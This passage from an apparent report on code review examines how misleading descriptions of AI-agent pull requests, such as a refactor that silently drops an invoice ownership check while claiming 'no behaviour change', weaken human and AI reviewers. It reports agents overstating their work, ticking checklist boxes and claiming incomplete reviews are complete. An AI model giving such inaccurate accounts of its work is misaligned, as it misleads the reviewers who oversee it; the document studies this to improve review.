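Teams could also hide the author's name, as some academic journals do in peer review. This removes cues about status and about whether an AI wrote the change, but reviewers would still read the description first, including claims like "no behaviour change".

In the labelling experiments described earlier, labels for seniority or AI authorship had no clear effect on how well people judged the code, so there is little reason to expect a large benefit. Reviewers might also guess who wrote a change from its description, because coding agents have recognisable writing styles and heavy emoji use reduces the number of likely authors. Hiding the description until later would remove that clue too.

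### Automated reviewers

Framing also influences automated reviewers. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the pull request's text before review restored detection in all affected cases.

Having a model commit to a judgement first seems to help less. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in C and C++ functions using notes from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely claimed that a missing check was present. When one model gave a verdict before seeing the notes and then reconsidered, its accuracy on functions with false notes rose by only 5 percentage points. True notes also became slightly more useful. Liu and Gao tried this only on the functions set aside for developing their methods, not on new ones. Checking each claim in a separate step helped more, adding 12 points for the same model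 in a later test on unseen functions. A second model gained half as much, which may have been due to chance.

These results are about models, and people may behave differently. But in an earlier trial, Liu and Gao saw a model abandon its own correct judgements because a note contradicted them. A reviewer who crosses out her doubt after reading "All 42 tests pass" would be making the same mistake.

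### What reviewers would lose

The most serious objection to reading the code first is that a diff often doesn't show why someone made a change. In research cited by Bouraffa and Zaidman, engineers said they got the reason mainly from the description. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, whose most common difficulty with changes to several files was understanding the overall impact, including what the author intended.

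Reviewers who read the diff first still get the author's explanation later, and they can learn the purpose of the change from the issue before they start. If there is no issue, the developer's instructions to the agent could serve instead. They were also written before the code, and some participants in the eye-tracking study described earlier used a prompt like this as a requirement to check the code against. When neither exists, or the issue is one vague line, diff-first review is probably a bad idea, because the reviewer may spend half an hour working out something that the description explains in a sentence.

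Large changes are also harder to review without a description, because a reviewer may be tired by the time she reaches the important files. In the survey, 42.4% of developers said they follow the order in which files are displayed. A tool could list the affected parts of the system without saying whether the change is safe. Early notes on a large change are also more likely to be wrong. One developer in the survey wrote a comment, then found that a later file made it irrelevant. Reviewers should therefore keep their notes private until they have read everything, including the description, or the author will have to answer questions that the description already answers.

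The next objection is that it takes longer. Whether the time is worth it depends on how often it prevents an expensive mistake, and the formula from the previous section can give a rough idea. Suppose diff-first review adds five minutes and raises the chance of catching a fault from 35% to 50% when the description is falsely reassuring. If a missed fault wastes ten hours, the extra time pays off when more than about one change in 18 has both a fault and a description that hides it:

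*p* × 0.15 × 10 hours > 1/12 hour, so *p* > 0.056

That threshold is high for ordinary changes. If a missed fault wastes a thousand hours, as it might in access control, the threshold is about one in 1,800. Diff-first review therefore makes more sense for changes to permissions, payments and data deletion than for every pull request. A reviewer whose workload has doubled will probably skip a step that applies to everything. Buçinca and colleagues also suggest reserving cognitive forcing for the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

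Reviewers will also peek at the description, since it is one click away, and they have probably already seen the title in a notification or a list of open pull requests. In the invoice example, the title could include the words "Pure refactor". A tool could replace the title with the issue's title and keep the description closed until the reviewer submits her notes, but it can't stop her from typing "looks fine" to get past the screen. A reviewer who peeks is still no worse off than she is now, unless the team assumes that a completed form means she read the code independently.

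### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment proposed earlier gives everyone the same faulty diff and varies the description. It could also test diff-first review if half the participants read the description before the diff and the other half read it after. In the simplest version, the diff would contain one planted fault, and the description would be either neutral, such as "Changes how `get_invoice` looks up invoices", or persuasive, such as "Pure refactor. No behaviour change. All 42 tests pass."

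Suppose reviewers normally find the fault half the time, a persuasive description lowers that to 35%, and reading the diff first removes the whole loss. The four groups would then have these detection rates:

| | Description before the diff | Description after the diff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% |
| Persuasive | 35% | 50% |

Showing that the persuasive description does harm requires only the two groups in the "before" column. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is:

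*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)²

*n* = 7.84 × 0.4775 / 0.0225 ≈ 167

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The expression after them measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference.

Showing that diff-first review reduces the harm takes more people. The researchers have to compare the 15-point loss in one column with the loss of zero in the other, and chance variation in all four groups affects that comparison:

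*n* = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 0.0225

*n* = 7.84 × 0.9775 / 0.0225 ≈ 341

That makes about 1,360 people across the four groups, but even then the researchers couldn't rule out a small remaining loss. If the two groups in the "after" column did equally well, the persuasive description might still be lowering reviewers' performance by up to 7 or 8 points. If diff-first review removed only half the loss, the researchers would need about 1,355 people per group, or more than 5,400 in all.

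Recruiting enough participants would be difficult. *First Come First Served* got usable results from 106 of the 372 people who opened the study. At that rate, about 4,800 people would have to open this one.

A smaller experiment could give everyone the persuasive description and vary only when they read it. If reading the diff first raised detection from 35% to 50%, the experiment would need 334 people in two equal groups. A team could learn from it whether the practice helps when descriptions mislead, which may be all the team wants to know. The experiment wouldn't show whether the practice counters persuasion in particular or just makes people read more carefully, or what its drawbacks are when descriptions are honest.

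Alternatively, about 341 people would be enough if each reviewed four different changes, one under each condition. However, someone who catches one false description might become suspicious of later ones. To address this, the researchers could vary the order of the conditions and check whether the results hold for each person's first review.

Whatever the size, everyone should write notes, including those who read the description first. Otherwise the diff-first groups might do better only because writing made them think. The researchers should also compare the notes written before the description appears with the final comments, to see whether reviewers never noticed the fault or noticed it and dropped it after reading the description. As in the earlier proposal, some of the diffs should be sound. Since file position clearly affected detection of only one of the two faults in *First Come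 First Served*, the researchers should plant several kinds of fault across different diffs before they recommend the practice.

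## Checklists and explicit review strategies

In an experiment with 150 people, asking reviewers to look for security problems raised the share of planted security flaws they found from 12% to 54%. Adding a checklist to the request made no detectable difference. None of the experiments in this section varied the pull-request description, so it is only an inference that a checklist protects reviewers from a misleading description.

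### How a list could counter framing

In the invoice example, a reviewer who reads "Pure refactor" will probably check whether the new code is tidy. Suppose the team had written a checklist for its billing code months earlier, and it included the question "Who may read this record, and which line enforces that?" Unlike diff-first review, the checklist wouldn't keep her from forming a reassuring first impression, but she would still have to look in the code for the answer.

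Without guidance, reviewers mostly find problems that make code harder to maintain, rather than errors in what it does. Maintainability problems made up 75% of the defects found in code review in research that Rahman and colleagues cite in their study of file order. These problems may be more common than functional errors, but a description that promises a cleanup probably draws even more attention to them.

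The protection a checklist gives depends on how the team chooses it. A team might have a short checklist for refactors and a longer one for sensitive changes. If the reviewer chooses between them by the pull request's title, the agent effectively chooses the short one by writing "refactor". Choosing by file path avoids this, because every change to the billing code then gets the question about access.

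Researchers have tested several kinds of checklists and review strategies. A general checklist covers common mistakes of all kinds, while a security checklist covers ways someone could misuse the code. A guided strategy also sets the order of work, for example by having the reviewer apply each item to one method at a time. Tests-first review sets only the order, and the reviewer decides what to look for.

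### Asking for security problems

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 people, most of them professional developers, a 160-line Java change with two security flaws. The change let users register for a web service. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's e-mail address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

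The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group got no special instructions. Another heard that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same information plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, cut down from a list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The other had only the seven items relevant to this change.

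| | Found the password in the log | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Asked to look for security issues (41) | 46% | 61% |
| Asked, with 22-item checklist (35) | 46% | 57% |
| Asked, with 7-item checklist (41) | 46% | 68% |

The last figure is 28 of 41 people, which the paper misprints as 61%. Braz and colleagues also say that the request made people eight times more likely to find a flaw, but eight is the odds ratio. The probability of finding a flaw rose about 4.4-fold, which is still a very large effect for one short instruction.

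The checklists' effect is uncertain, even though the figures in the first column are identical. Compared with the request alone, the seven-item list could plausibly have raised detection of the weak password protection by as much as 28 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 13. Everyone with a checklist also got the request, so the experiment doesn't show what a checklist does alone. Giving reviewers a list of security questions presumably also prompts them to think about security, so a team that uses only a checklist may get much of the same benefit.

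Participants' comments suggest why the checklists added so little. Several people who missed the weak password protection blamed a lack of knowledge. One had looked at MD5 and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". An item about password protection can draw reviewers' attention to the right line, but they won't learn from it that MD5 is broken unless it names MD5. Others read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it helped.

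This experiment resembles the invoice example in that the researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and all tests passed. The 33 people in the first group, who were not asked to look for security problems, caught 8 of a possible 66 flaws. No group worked without the assurance, so it may have made no difference, but asking people to look for security problems evidently helped despite it.

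The same request would probably have less effect in everyday reviews, for two reasons. Participants who hear that the researchers care about security can guess that the code contains a security problem. A reviewer who sees the same sentence on every pull request may stop noticing it. The request may also cause false alarms, which this experiment couldn't measure properly because everyone reviewed the same flawed change.

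The invoice fault also differs from the two planted flaws, which were in code that reviewers could recognise as bad. The fault in the rewritten `get_invoice` is a missing line, so a reviewer who scans the new code for security problems may find nothing wrong. For refactors, a more specific request, such as "look for protections that the old code had and the new code lacks", would probably work better.

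### General lists and guided steps

The evidence for general checklists is mixed. Braz and colleagues summarise several experiments on older, more formal inspections. In one, students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms as students without one, but other experiments found no significant difference. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may reduce performance on simpler ones, and that no review strategy is best everywhere.

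An experiment at an Indian outsourcing company only weakly supports that conclusion. Seventy professional developers reviewed one small and two large changes to a text editor, looking for faults in what the code did. One group reviewed however they liked, a second used an 18-item checklist, and a third used a guided version of the checklist, in which a tool highlighted each class and method in turn and showed only the items that applied to it. At least one item related to each fault, but no item revealed where a fault was.

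Reviewers found few of the faults, on average 12.5% of those in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% of those in the two large ones. Most of them didn't normally review code, and many couldn't answer basic questions about what the changes did. The guided checklist was associated with better results on the small change, and the plain checklist with better and faster results on one of the large ones. But some of these results rely on a lenient threshold (p < 0.1), and there were twelve comparisons with unaided review (three changes, two kinds of checklist and two measures of performance). At that threshold, about one of the twelve would look significant by chance.

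The guided version also took people about half an hour longer, and it may have made their reviews of the other large change worse. The researchers suspect that it gave reviewers too little freedom to work in their own way. That would be a serious drawback for experienced reviewers, who adapt their approach to each change.

Step-by-step guidance has worked better in debugging. In *Explicit Programming Strategies* (2019), developers who followed a written strategy got significantly further in locating a fault than developers who chose their own approach. In a design task, guided developers wrote more tests but didn't get significantly further with the program itself. Written steps may help a reviewer less because, unlike someone debugging, she has no symptom to work backwards from.

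There are few such experiments. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, examined 139 papers published up to 2019 and found that researchers had mostly evaluated review aids without human participants.

### Reading the tests first

In the experiment mentioned earlier, *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019), reviewing tests first had a drawback as well as a benefit. Developers reviewed two changes to a small open-source project, and the table shows the average share of planted problems they found. Maintainability problems include misleading names and functions that do too much.

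| | Tests first | Main code first | Main code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the main code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems in the main code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% | n/a |
| Maintainability problems in the tests | 18% | 13% | n/a |

Only the differences in the two middle rows are statistically significant. People who started with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests, but well under half as many of the maintainability problems in the main code. Both groups took about seven minutes, so the order seems to have shifted their attention rather than increased it.

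That could be a good trade for a team that relies heavily on test results, since a faulty test can hide a bug in the program. But tests-first review wouldn't help in the invoice example, because it starts with the tests that the pull request changes, and this one changes none. The reviewer would have to open the existing tests, which the diff doesn't show, to discover that none of them requests another user's invoice.

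When an agent has written new tests, reading them before the code could even add to the description's framing. Some developers interviewed by Spadini and colleagues liked starting with tests because tests show what the code is supposed to do. If the agent misunderstood the task, its tests describe the wrong behavior, and the reviewer then reads the code expecting that behavior.

Few developers review the tests first. Of 103 survey respondents, 18% always or almost always did, and 40% never or almost never did. Many considered the main code more important and wanted to read it while they were fresh. One wrote that "the longer you are reviewing, the more sloppy you get".

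Automated testing may make reviewers even less interested in the tests themselves. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier analysis of review comments on tests, *When testing meets code review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018). After projects adopted GitHub Actions, which can run tests automatically, reviewers wrote less about defects and how to improve the tests. Passing tests may have reassured them, or the automated checks may have caught problems that people used to discuss, but the comments alone don't show which.

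### Turning the invoice claims into checks

A reviewer can also build a short checklist from the description by replacing each claim with a question they can answer only from the code or the tests.

| Claim | Check | Answer in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| "Pure refactor" | Where does the new code do the job of each removed line? | `find_or_404` does the lookup and returns the error. Nothing replaces `require_owner`. |
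| "No behaviour change" | Which conditions were removed, and who can get past now? | The ownership condition. Any logged-in user can read any invoice. |
| "All 42 tests pass" | Which test would fail if access control broke? | None. |

Each question requires a specific answer, such as a line, a condition or the name of a test. "Is this really a refactor?" would be a worse check because the reviewer could answer yes from a general impression. The last question is useful even when the code is fine, because it would also expose a description that overstates how much certainty the tests provide.

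However, a checklist built from the description covers only what the description mentions. The selective version reads, "Replaces the hand-written lookup with `find_or_404`. All 42 tests pass." The reviewer turns the first sentence into "Does `find_or_404` look up the invoice?", and the answer is yes. Only the question about tests might lead her to the problem, and only if she thinks to ask about access. So the first two checks in the table belong on a fixed list for every refactor and every change to sensitive code, whatever the description claims.

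### GitHub's routine for agent pull requests

GitHub's guide to reviewing agent pull requests presents similar advice as a ten-minute routine. The reviewer first checks the file list and diff size to decide whether the change is narrow or complex. Next she looks for anything that weakens the automated tests, such as skipped tests or lower code coverage requirements. She then searches the project for existing versions of any new helper functions.

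The longest step, at three minutes, is to trace the most important path through the changed code from input to output, checking permissions and unusual values. Security checks follow for changes that involve AI workflows or untrusted input. Finally, for any significant change in logic, she asks for a test that fails on the old code.

The guide recommends asking for a breakdown or a smaller pull request when the description is empty or the reviewer can't state the purpose in one sentence, but the routine has no step for reading the description. This keeps the agent's account from directing the review. However, the decision she makes in the first two minutes determines how deeply she reviews everything else, and it is easy to get wrong. The invoice change looks narrow because it is tiny, yet it changes logic, which the guide counts as complex. The word "refactor" could easily lead her to give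 it only a quick look.

Tracing the path is the step most likely to reveal the missing ownership check. The request for a test probably wouldn't reveal it. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new is good evidence that a bug fix works, but a refactor isn't supposed to fix anything. For a refactor, the reviewer needs a test that passes on the old code and would fail if the new code had lost existing behavior, such as a test that requests another user's invoice and checks that access is denied.

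The guide reports no evidence that reviewers who follow the routine find more faults, and GitHub sells both coding agents and the automated reviewer that the guide recommends running first. Many practitioners set their own conditions for reviewing a pull request. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 59.5% described requirements such as a human explanation of the change, disclosure of AI use, a description that matches the code, or a clear owner. The survey also found that 45% limited their workload by asking for smaller changes, using templates or rejecting pull requests. One respondent wrote, "I no longer review broad generated refactors in one pass." These conditions save reviewers' time, but a small, well-explained pull request with a named owner could meet all of them and still contain a flaw that exposes everyone's invoices.

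### Ticks without reading

A reviewer can tick every item on a checklist without examining anything. Braz and colleagues used a tool that warned reviewers about unanswered items, but it couldn't detect whether they had thought about the items they answered.

In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) prototyped changes to the review screen to encourage better habits. One prototype was a form with three empty fields for possible solutions, meant to stop reviewers from settling on their first idea, but people filled in only one. Another guided reviewers from change to change, with the code author's explanation beside each. Everyone used it, and nobody skipped a change.

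Only eight people tested the prototypes, three in the early rounds and five at the end. The final test measured whether they found the tools clear and pleasant to use, and the researchers left the effect on bias for later work. Their conclusion that the guide prevents tired reviewers from skipping code is therefore premature, and reviewers who visit every change may still not examine each one.

Jetzen and colleagues note that the guide could bias reviewers because it relies on the author's comments. This is a particular problem when the author is an agent. In the invoice example, the reviewer would see the deleted line, but next to it she might read "The shared helper now handles this." A safer version would take her to each change but hide the explanation until she had written down what the change did.

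Written answers to checklist items are harder to fake than ticks. If the item is "Name the test that would fail if access control broke", a reviewer who hasn't looked has to leave it blank or invent an answer, and a colleague can quickly check what they wrote. Written answers take longer, so they suit a list of three or four questions better than one of 22. No experiment described here compared written answers with ticks.

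### When the agent fills in the list

Many projects include a checklist in their pull-request template, with items such as "I have checked permissions". When an agent opens the pull request, it may tick these boxes itself. The ticked boxes are then part of the description, and they may persuade reviewers more than the rest of it because they look like the record of an inspection.

An agent that has misread the task will probably tick the wrong boxes too. Suppose one refactor in 50 drops a permission check, and the agent ticks "permissions unchanged" on every sound change and on 90% of the faulty ones. Seeing the tick should lower the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a dropped check only from 2% to 1.8%. If she skips her own check because of the tick, she gives up her best chance of finding the fault.

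These numbers are made up, and nobody seems to have measured how accurately agents complete review checklists. But the results on agents' reports of their own work aren't encouraging. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents that hadn't opened all the files still claimed about half the time that their review was complete.

Using a separate system to run the checks should help, provided it doesn't start from the first agent's description. GitHub's guide describes a workflow that runs its author's personal checklist against each diff and blocks the merge if it finds a critical problem. Kamalı and colleagues propose using specialised agents for different stages of review, with people deciding whether a change moves on. This proposal hasn't been tested, and people could end up approving changes without checking them if they see only the agents' verdicts.

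It would be safer to have the agents collect material for the answers. For the invoice change, an agent could list every condition the diff removes and every test that calls `get_invoice` as a different user. The first list would contain `require_owner` and the second would be empty. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the ownership check mattered, but she would no longer have to notice its removal herself.

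## Making the description's claims checkable

A team can also require that a description's claims be checkable. For example, a tool can compare the description with the diff, or the author can attach evidence that the reviewer can rerun. Most measures of this kind are still proposals. Researchers have tested two of them, splitting changes and supplying an AI-written review, in controlled experiments with people. Neither helped reviewers find significantly more of the planted faults.

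### Comparing the description with the diff automatically

A mismatch detector would check a pull request before review and warn the reviewer if the description doesn't match the diff. Gong and colleagues recommend building one into the systems that produce agents' pull requests. Their own inconsistency score is too weak for this, since it missed almost half of the misaligned descriptions in their sample and would give the invoice description 0.97 out of 1. They also tried flagging a pull request only if a second method, based on closeness of meaning, flagged it too. This made the flags barely more reliable (76% correct instead of 74%) and caught fewer mismatches (45% instead of 55%).

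Language models catch more mismatches but raise many false alarms. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six open-source models on commit messages, which are shorter than pull-request descriptions. They had a model alter accurate messages by introducing one of seven kinds of error, such as a wrong file name, a false purpose or the omission of a significant change. On average, the six models flagged 86% of the altered messages, but also 36% of the accurate ones.

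If 50 of a company's next 1,000 pull requests had misleading descriptions, a detector with those average rates would flag 43 of them, along with 344 of the 950 accurate ones. Only one warning in nine would be right, and reviewers would soon ignore the warnings. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced false alarms but made them miss more errors. Newer models may both raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer errors. The rates may also differ for mistakes that agents make themselves, because the errors in the test were artificial.

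The models were better at spotting a wrong component, file path or operation than a false purpose. The false claim in the invoice description, "Pure refactor", is of the harder kind. The description names no wrong file, and a detector has to work out what the old code did before it can tell that the claim is false.

Omissions are difficult to detect for a different reason. Both sentences in the selective version of the invoice description are true, so a detector has to start from the diff. It also has to judge which omissions matter, because reporting every change the description leaves out would bury the deleted `require_owner` among renamed variables. A cruder tool might work better here, one that reports every deleted call to a function on the team's list of permission checks, whatever the description says.

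An overconfident description matches the diff, so a detector has to examine the evidence the description cites. If the agent had kept the ownership check and cited the 42 tests as proof, a tool could delete the call to `require_owner` and rerun them. All 42 would still pass, which would show that none of them tests ownership. This technique, called mutation testing, gives the reviewer a test result instead of another opinion, but it takes a lot of computing time because each change needs its own test run.

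### A second description from the diff alone

A team could also have a second model describe the change without seeing the agent's description, the issue or the agent's notes. The reviewer then reads the two descriptions side by side. For the invoice change, the second description might read "Replaces the lookup with `find_or_404` and removes the call to `require_owner`." A reviewer who saw that next to "Pure refactor" would probably notice the removed call.

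It might also say "Simplifies `get_invoice` by using a shared helper", which repeats the agent's mistake in different words. Two models with similar training may both treat the deleted line as boilerplate. The reviewer may then take the agreement between two fluent texts as confirmation.

Whether the second text helps therefore depends on how often it mentions the fault and how much less carefully the reviewer checks the code when it doesn't. In this made-up example, she finds the fault 50% of the time without a second text, 90% of the time with one that mentions the deletion, and 25% of the time with one that doesn't.

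| Second text mentions the deletion | Reviewer finds the fault |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 25% = 64% |
| 30% of the time | 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 25% = 44.5% |

In the second row, she would have done better without it. No study described here gives the real figures. The nearest evidence from people is discouraging, because developers who started from ChatGPT's review in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues collectively looked in fewer places.

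Having the second model list each removed condition, with the location of its replacement in the new code, is probably safer than having it write a summary. The reviewer can check the entries one at a time, and a blank entry is easier to notice than an omission from a summary.

### Evidence attached to each claim

Reviewers say they are already wary of claims like "no behaviour change". In their study of triage and accountability, Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners how willing they were to accept eight types of change without further explanation once the automated checks had passed. For refactors described as not changing behaviour, 52% were likely or very likely to accept the change if a human wrote it, and 20% if an AI did. This was the largest gap of the eight, but Rahman and colleagues call it an upper bound on the effect of authorship because the questions about AI always came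 second and were worded slightly differently.

Only 5% of reviewers said they were willing to accept AI-written changes to authentication and other security-sensitive code without asking anything. The invoice change is security-sensitive, but it is titled as a refactor. If reviewers act as they say they do, the word "refactor" could make them about four times as likely to accept the change without asking anything.

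The remedy is to ask for evidence that fits the claim. Some respondents in the study already ask for tests that fail before a change and pass after it, which suit bug fixes. The invoice refactor needs the test of existing behaviour suggested earlier, which could look like this:

```python
def test_other_user_cannot_read_invoice():
    invoice = create_invoice(owner=alice)
    with raises(Forbidden):
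        get_invoice(invoice.id, current_user=bob)
```

The reviewer, or the automated checks, would run it on both versions.

| | Existing 42 tests | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | Pass | Passes |
| Agent's rewrite | Pass | Fails |
| Rewrite with `require_owner` restored | Pass | Passes |

A reviewer can see from the second row within seconds that "No behaviour change" is false, without interpreting the diff. But someone has to think to test another user's access first, and an agent that overlooked the ownership check probably won't.

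Running the old and new code on the same requests and comparing the responses depends less on guessing the fault in advance. With three users who each own one invoice, there are nine possible requests. The old code returns three invoices and refuses six requests, while the new code returns an invoice all nine times. The comparison shows six differences without needing a rule about ownership. Someone still has to include requests from users who don't own the invoice. Replaying a day of ordinary traffic might miss the fault, because customers mostly open their own invoices.

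In *Bring Receipts* (Grebenyuk, 2026), iOS developer Alex Grebenyuk describes a working version of this approach. His agents first reproduce a bug on a build without the fix, and stop if they can't. They then supply before-and-after screenshots, where the logic allows, tests that fail without the fix, and checks of other areas the change could affect. He argues that "the description matters more than the diff", and for low-risk changes he doesn't require anyone to read the code.

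Grebenyuk's argument is strongest for changes to a screen's appearance. One of his examples corrects the order of the times beside a progress bar in right-to-left languages, and two screenshots show that it worked. Screenshots of the invoice page would reassure reviewers without revealing the fault, because the page looks the same to its owner before and after the change. He acknowledges this limit, and a script raises the agent's own risk rating if the diff touches critical areas such as purchases or sign-in. A human would read the invoice change only if billing were one of those areas.

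He also has an agent review each change before it opens the pull request. Since he started doing this, the project's AI reviewer has flagged 1 of 11 pull requests, down from 10 of 23. The sample is small, and the drop shows only that the project's reviewer now finds little that the agent missed. The code may still contain many faults that both missed.

Evidence is also worth more if the agent couldn't have made it up. An agent can paste a log into a description as easily as a false sentence, whereas a link to the project's own test server lets the reviewer see the run and repeat it. She should still check that the pull request doesn't alter the tests or the server's settings. A description that separated these sources might read:

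> This change tidies up the invoice lookup. On the test server, 42 existing tests passed when rerun. Access to another user's invoice was not tested. The agent reported that behaviour is unchanged, but no person has checked this.

The third line helps the reviewer most, and it appears only if the template includes a question about access. The labels could also mislead, because "Checked by a person" may mean that somebody glanced at the page, and an agent could write the label itself. The review tool should therefore add the label from its own records, with the person's name and the check they did.

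In the triage study, a third of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules would require evidence suited to the type of change. One respondent wanted every AI-written database change to include a rollback note. The suggestions came from people who review code, but the study didn't test whether such evidence helps them find more faults.

### Smaller changes

A description's claims should be easier to check if the pull request does only one thing. A pull request that only refactors code should not change behaviour at all, but if it also adds a feature, the reviewer has to decide which changes in behaviour are intentional.

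*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested splitting pull requests with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The participants first got to know a small Java game by adding features to it. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes across seven files. The changes combined new behaviour for an enemy character with a refactor and contained three planted defects. Half the participants reviewed them as a single pull request, and the other half reviewed them as two, one for the new behaviour and one for the refactor. Each pull request had a descriptive title and no other text.

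| | One pull request | Two pull requests | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |

Splitting didn't help people find more defects. The published averages are compatible with anything from about 0.8 fewer defects per person to 0.4 more, out of three, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The drop in false alarms is the only statistically significant result in the table. It is based on seven comments, and the researchers chose not to correct for running several tests.

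We can't infer much from the experiment about large agent pull requests, because even the unsplit version was short. Di Biase and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tao and Kim in which students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when the changes were separate. Splitting may help more with a change of 2,000 lines than with one of 100. It can't help with the invoice change, which already has one stated purpose and only five changed lines.

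### Independent AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every line of every pull request, and the best ones now find most of the bugs that people have found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects and 800 from a large company. Each contained a bug that people had either pointed out during review or found and fixed after the merge. The AI reviewers got the repository, the diff and the description, but no hint that there was a bug.

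On the open-source projects, Claude Opus 5 listed the known bug among its top five findings 71.9% of the time, for about $3 per review. The best model from five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed.

The paper also says that people and the AI together would catch 82.1%. This figure follows from the way the researchers built the benchmark. Half the bugs came from human review comments, so people get credit for exactly 50%, and the AI adds 64.2% of the other half:

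50% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1%

Real reviewers may catch more or less than half of all bugs. The calculation also assumes that people review as carefully as before once they have the AI's findings, but the experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody noticed, or measure how many of the AI's other findings were false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review.

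Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on the company's code, partly because fewer of its bugs were visible in the diff alone. The invoice fault is visible in the diff, which should help the AI reviewer find it. However, Opus 5's lead over other models was smaller on refactors.

Descriptions can also mislead AI reviewers. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated the intended behaviour, which the code didn't implement. In another, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Yang and colleagues found that only about 8% of the reviewers' steps ran any code, so the models mostly judged by reading, as a person would.

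A team could therefore have the AI reviewer look for bugs first without the description, then again with it. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, removing the text restored detection in the affected cases. The first pass will raise some pointless questions about intent, but software can sort through them before anyone sees them.

Many companies seem to use the same kind of AI agent to review code as to write it. Kerner's *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that* (2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and so has an interest in showing that review is a problem. The survey's wording also leaves unclear whether the reviewer is the same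 agent in the same session or just the same product.

An agent that reviews code in the session where it wrote that code still has any misreading of the task in its context. A fresh session with no access to the earlier conversation removes the misreading, but not any blind spots the model has in general. The benchmark offers little support for using a different company's model to address those. Three combined reviews from different models found slightly fewer of the known bugs than three from the same model (66.8% against 68.0% for bugs caught before the merge, and 52.8% against 53.6% for the rest). But much of the benchmark's code predates coding agents, so the comparison doesn't show how well a model spots its own mistakes.

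In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. These checks catch false alarms, but not problems the tool fails to flag because it relied on a misleading description such as "Pure refactor".

### Who answers for the change

Disclosing AI use is the simplest rule about accountability, and projects have begun to adopt it. According to Rahman and colleagues, Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement. Other research cited by Rahman and colleagues found more disclosure and richer discussion in projects that adopted such policies, but these projects may differ from others in many ways.

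Disclosing that an AI wrote the code doesn't make the ownership check easier to see. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, labelling revisions as AI-generated had no detectable effect on whether people accepted incorrect ones. Rahman and colleagues call disclosure alone "too weak" and propose a record of what the agent generated, what a person revised, which checks were run, what remains uncertain and who will maintain the code.

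A named owner helps more, because the reviewer can question a person. A question such as "Who can read an invoice after this change?" is hard to answer without looking at the code, though the owner can forward it to the agent and paste back the answer. In the triage study, 42% of respondents wanted evidence, before reviewing an AI-written change, that a known person would maintain it, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. Respondents to the LeadDev survey disagreed about who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and a system merges it, with 48% choosing the person who requested the change and 14% choosing the person who approved it.

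Some requirements for starting a review may reward persuasive text. In the triage study, 57% of respondents want a clear description before they start a review, and 65% postpone AI-written changes whose descriptions are vague or generic. This saves reviewers time, but an agent can meet the requirement by improving the description without changing the code.

A second reviewer is a common safeguard for risky code. One respondent proposed that "AI-authored changes touching auth, permissions, or secrets require a domain owner review." Grebenyuk requires two reviewers for critical changes, and says the team behind Claude Code also uses zero, one or two human approvals depending on risk. A second reviewer adds less protection if a description such as "Pure refactor" misleads both reviewers in the same way, so at least one should read the diff before the description.

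Rotating reviewers is meant to interrupt the growing leniency that Yu and colleagues attribute to habit. A new reviewer hasn't formed that habit but may not know the system. In the LeadDev survey, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Rotating among people who already know the system would avoid this problem, if the team has enough of them.

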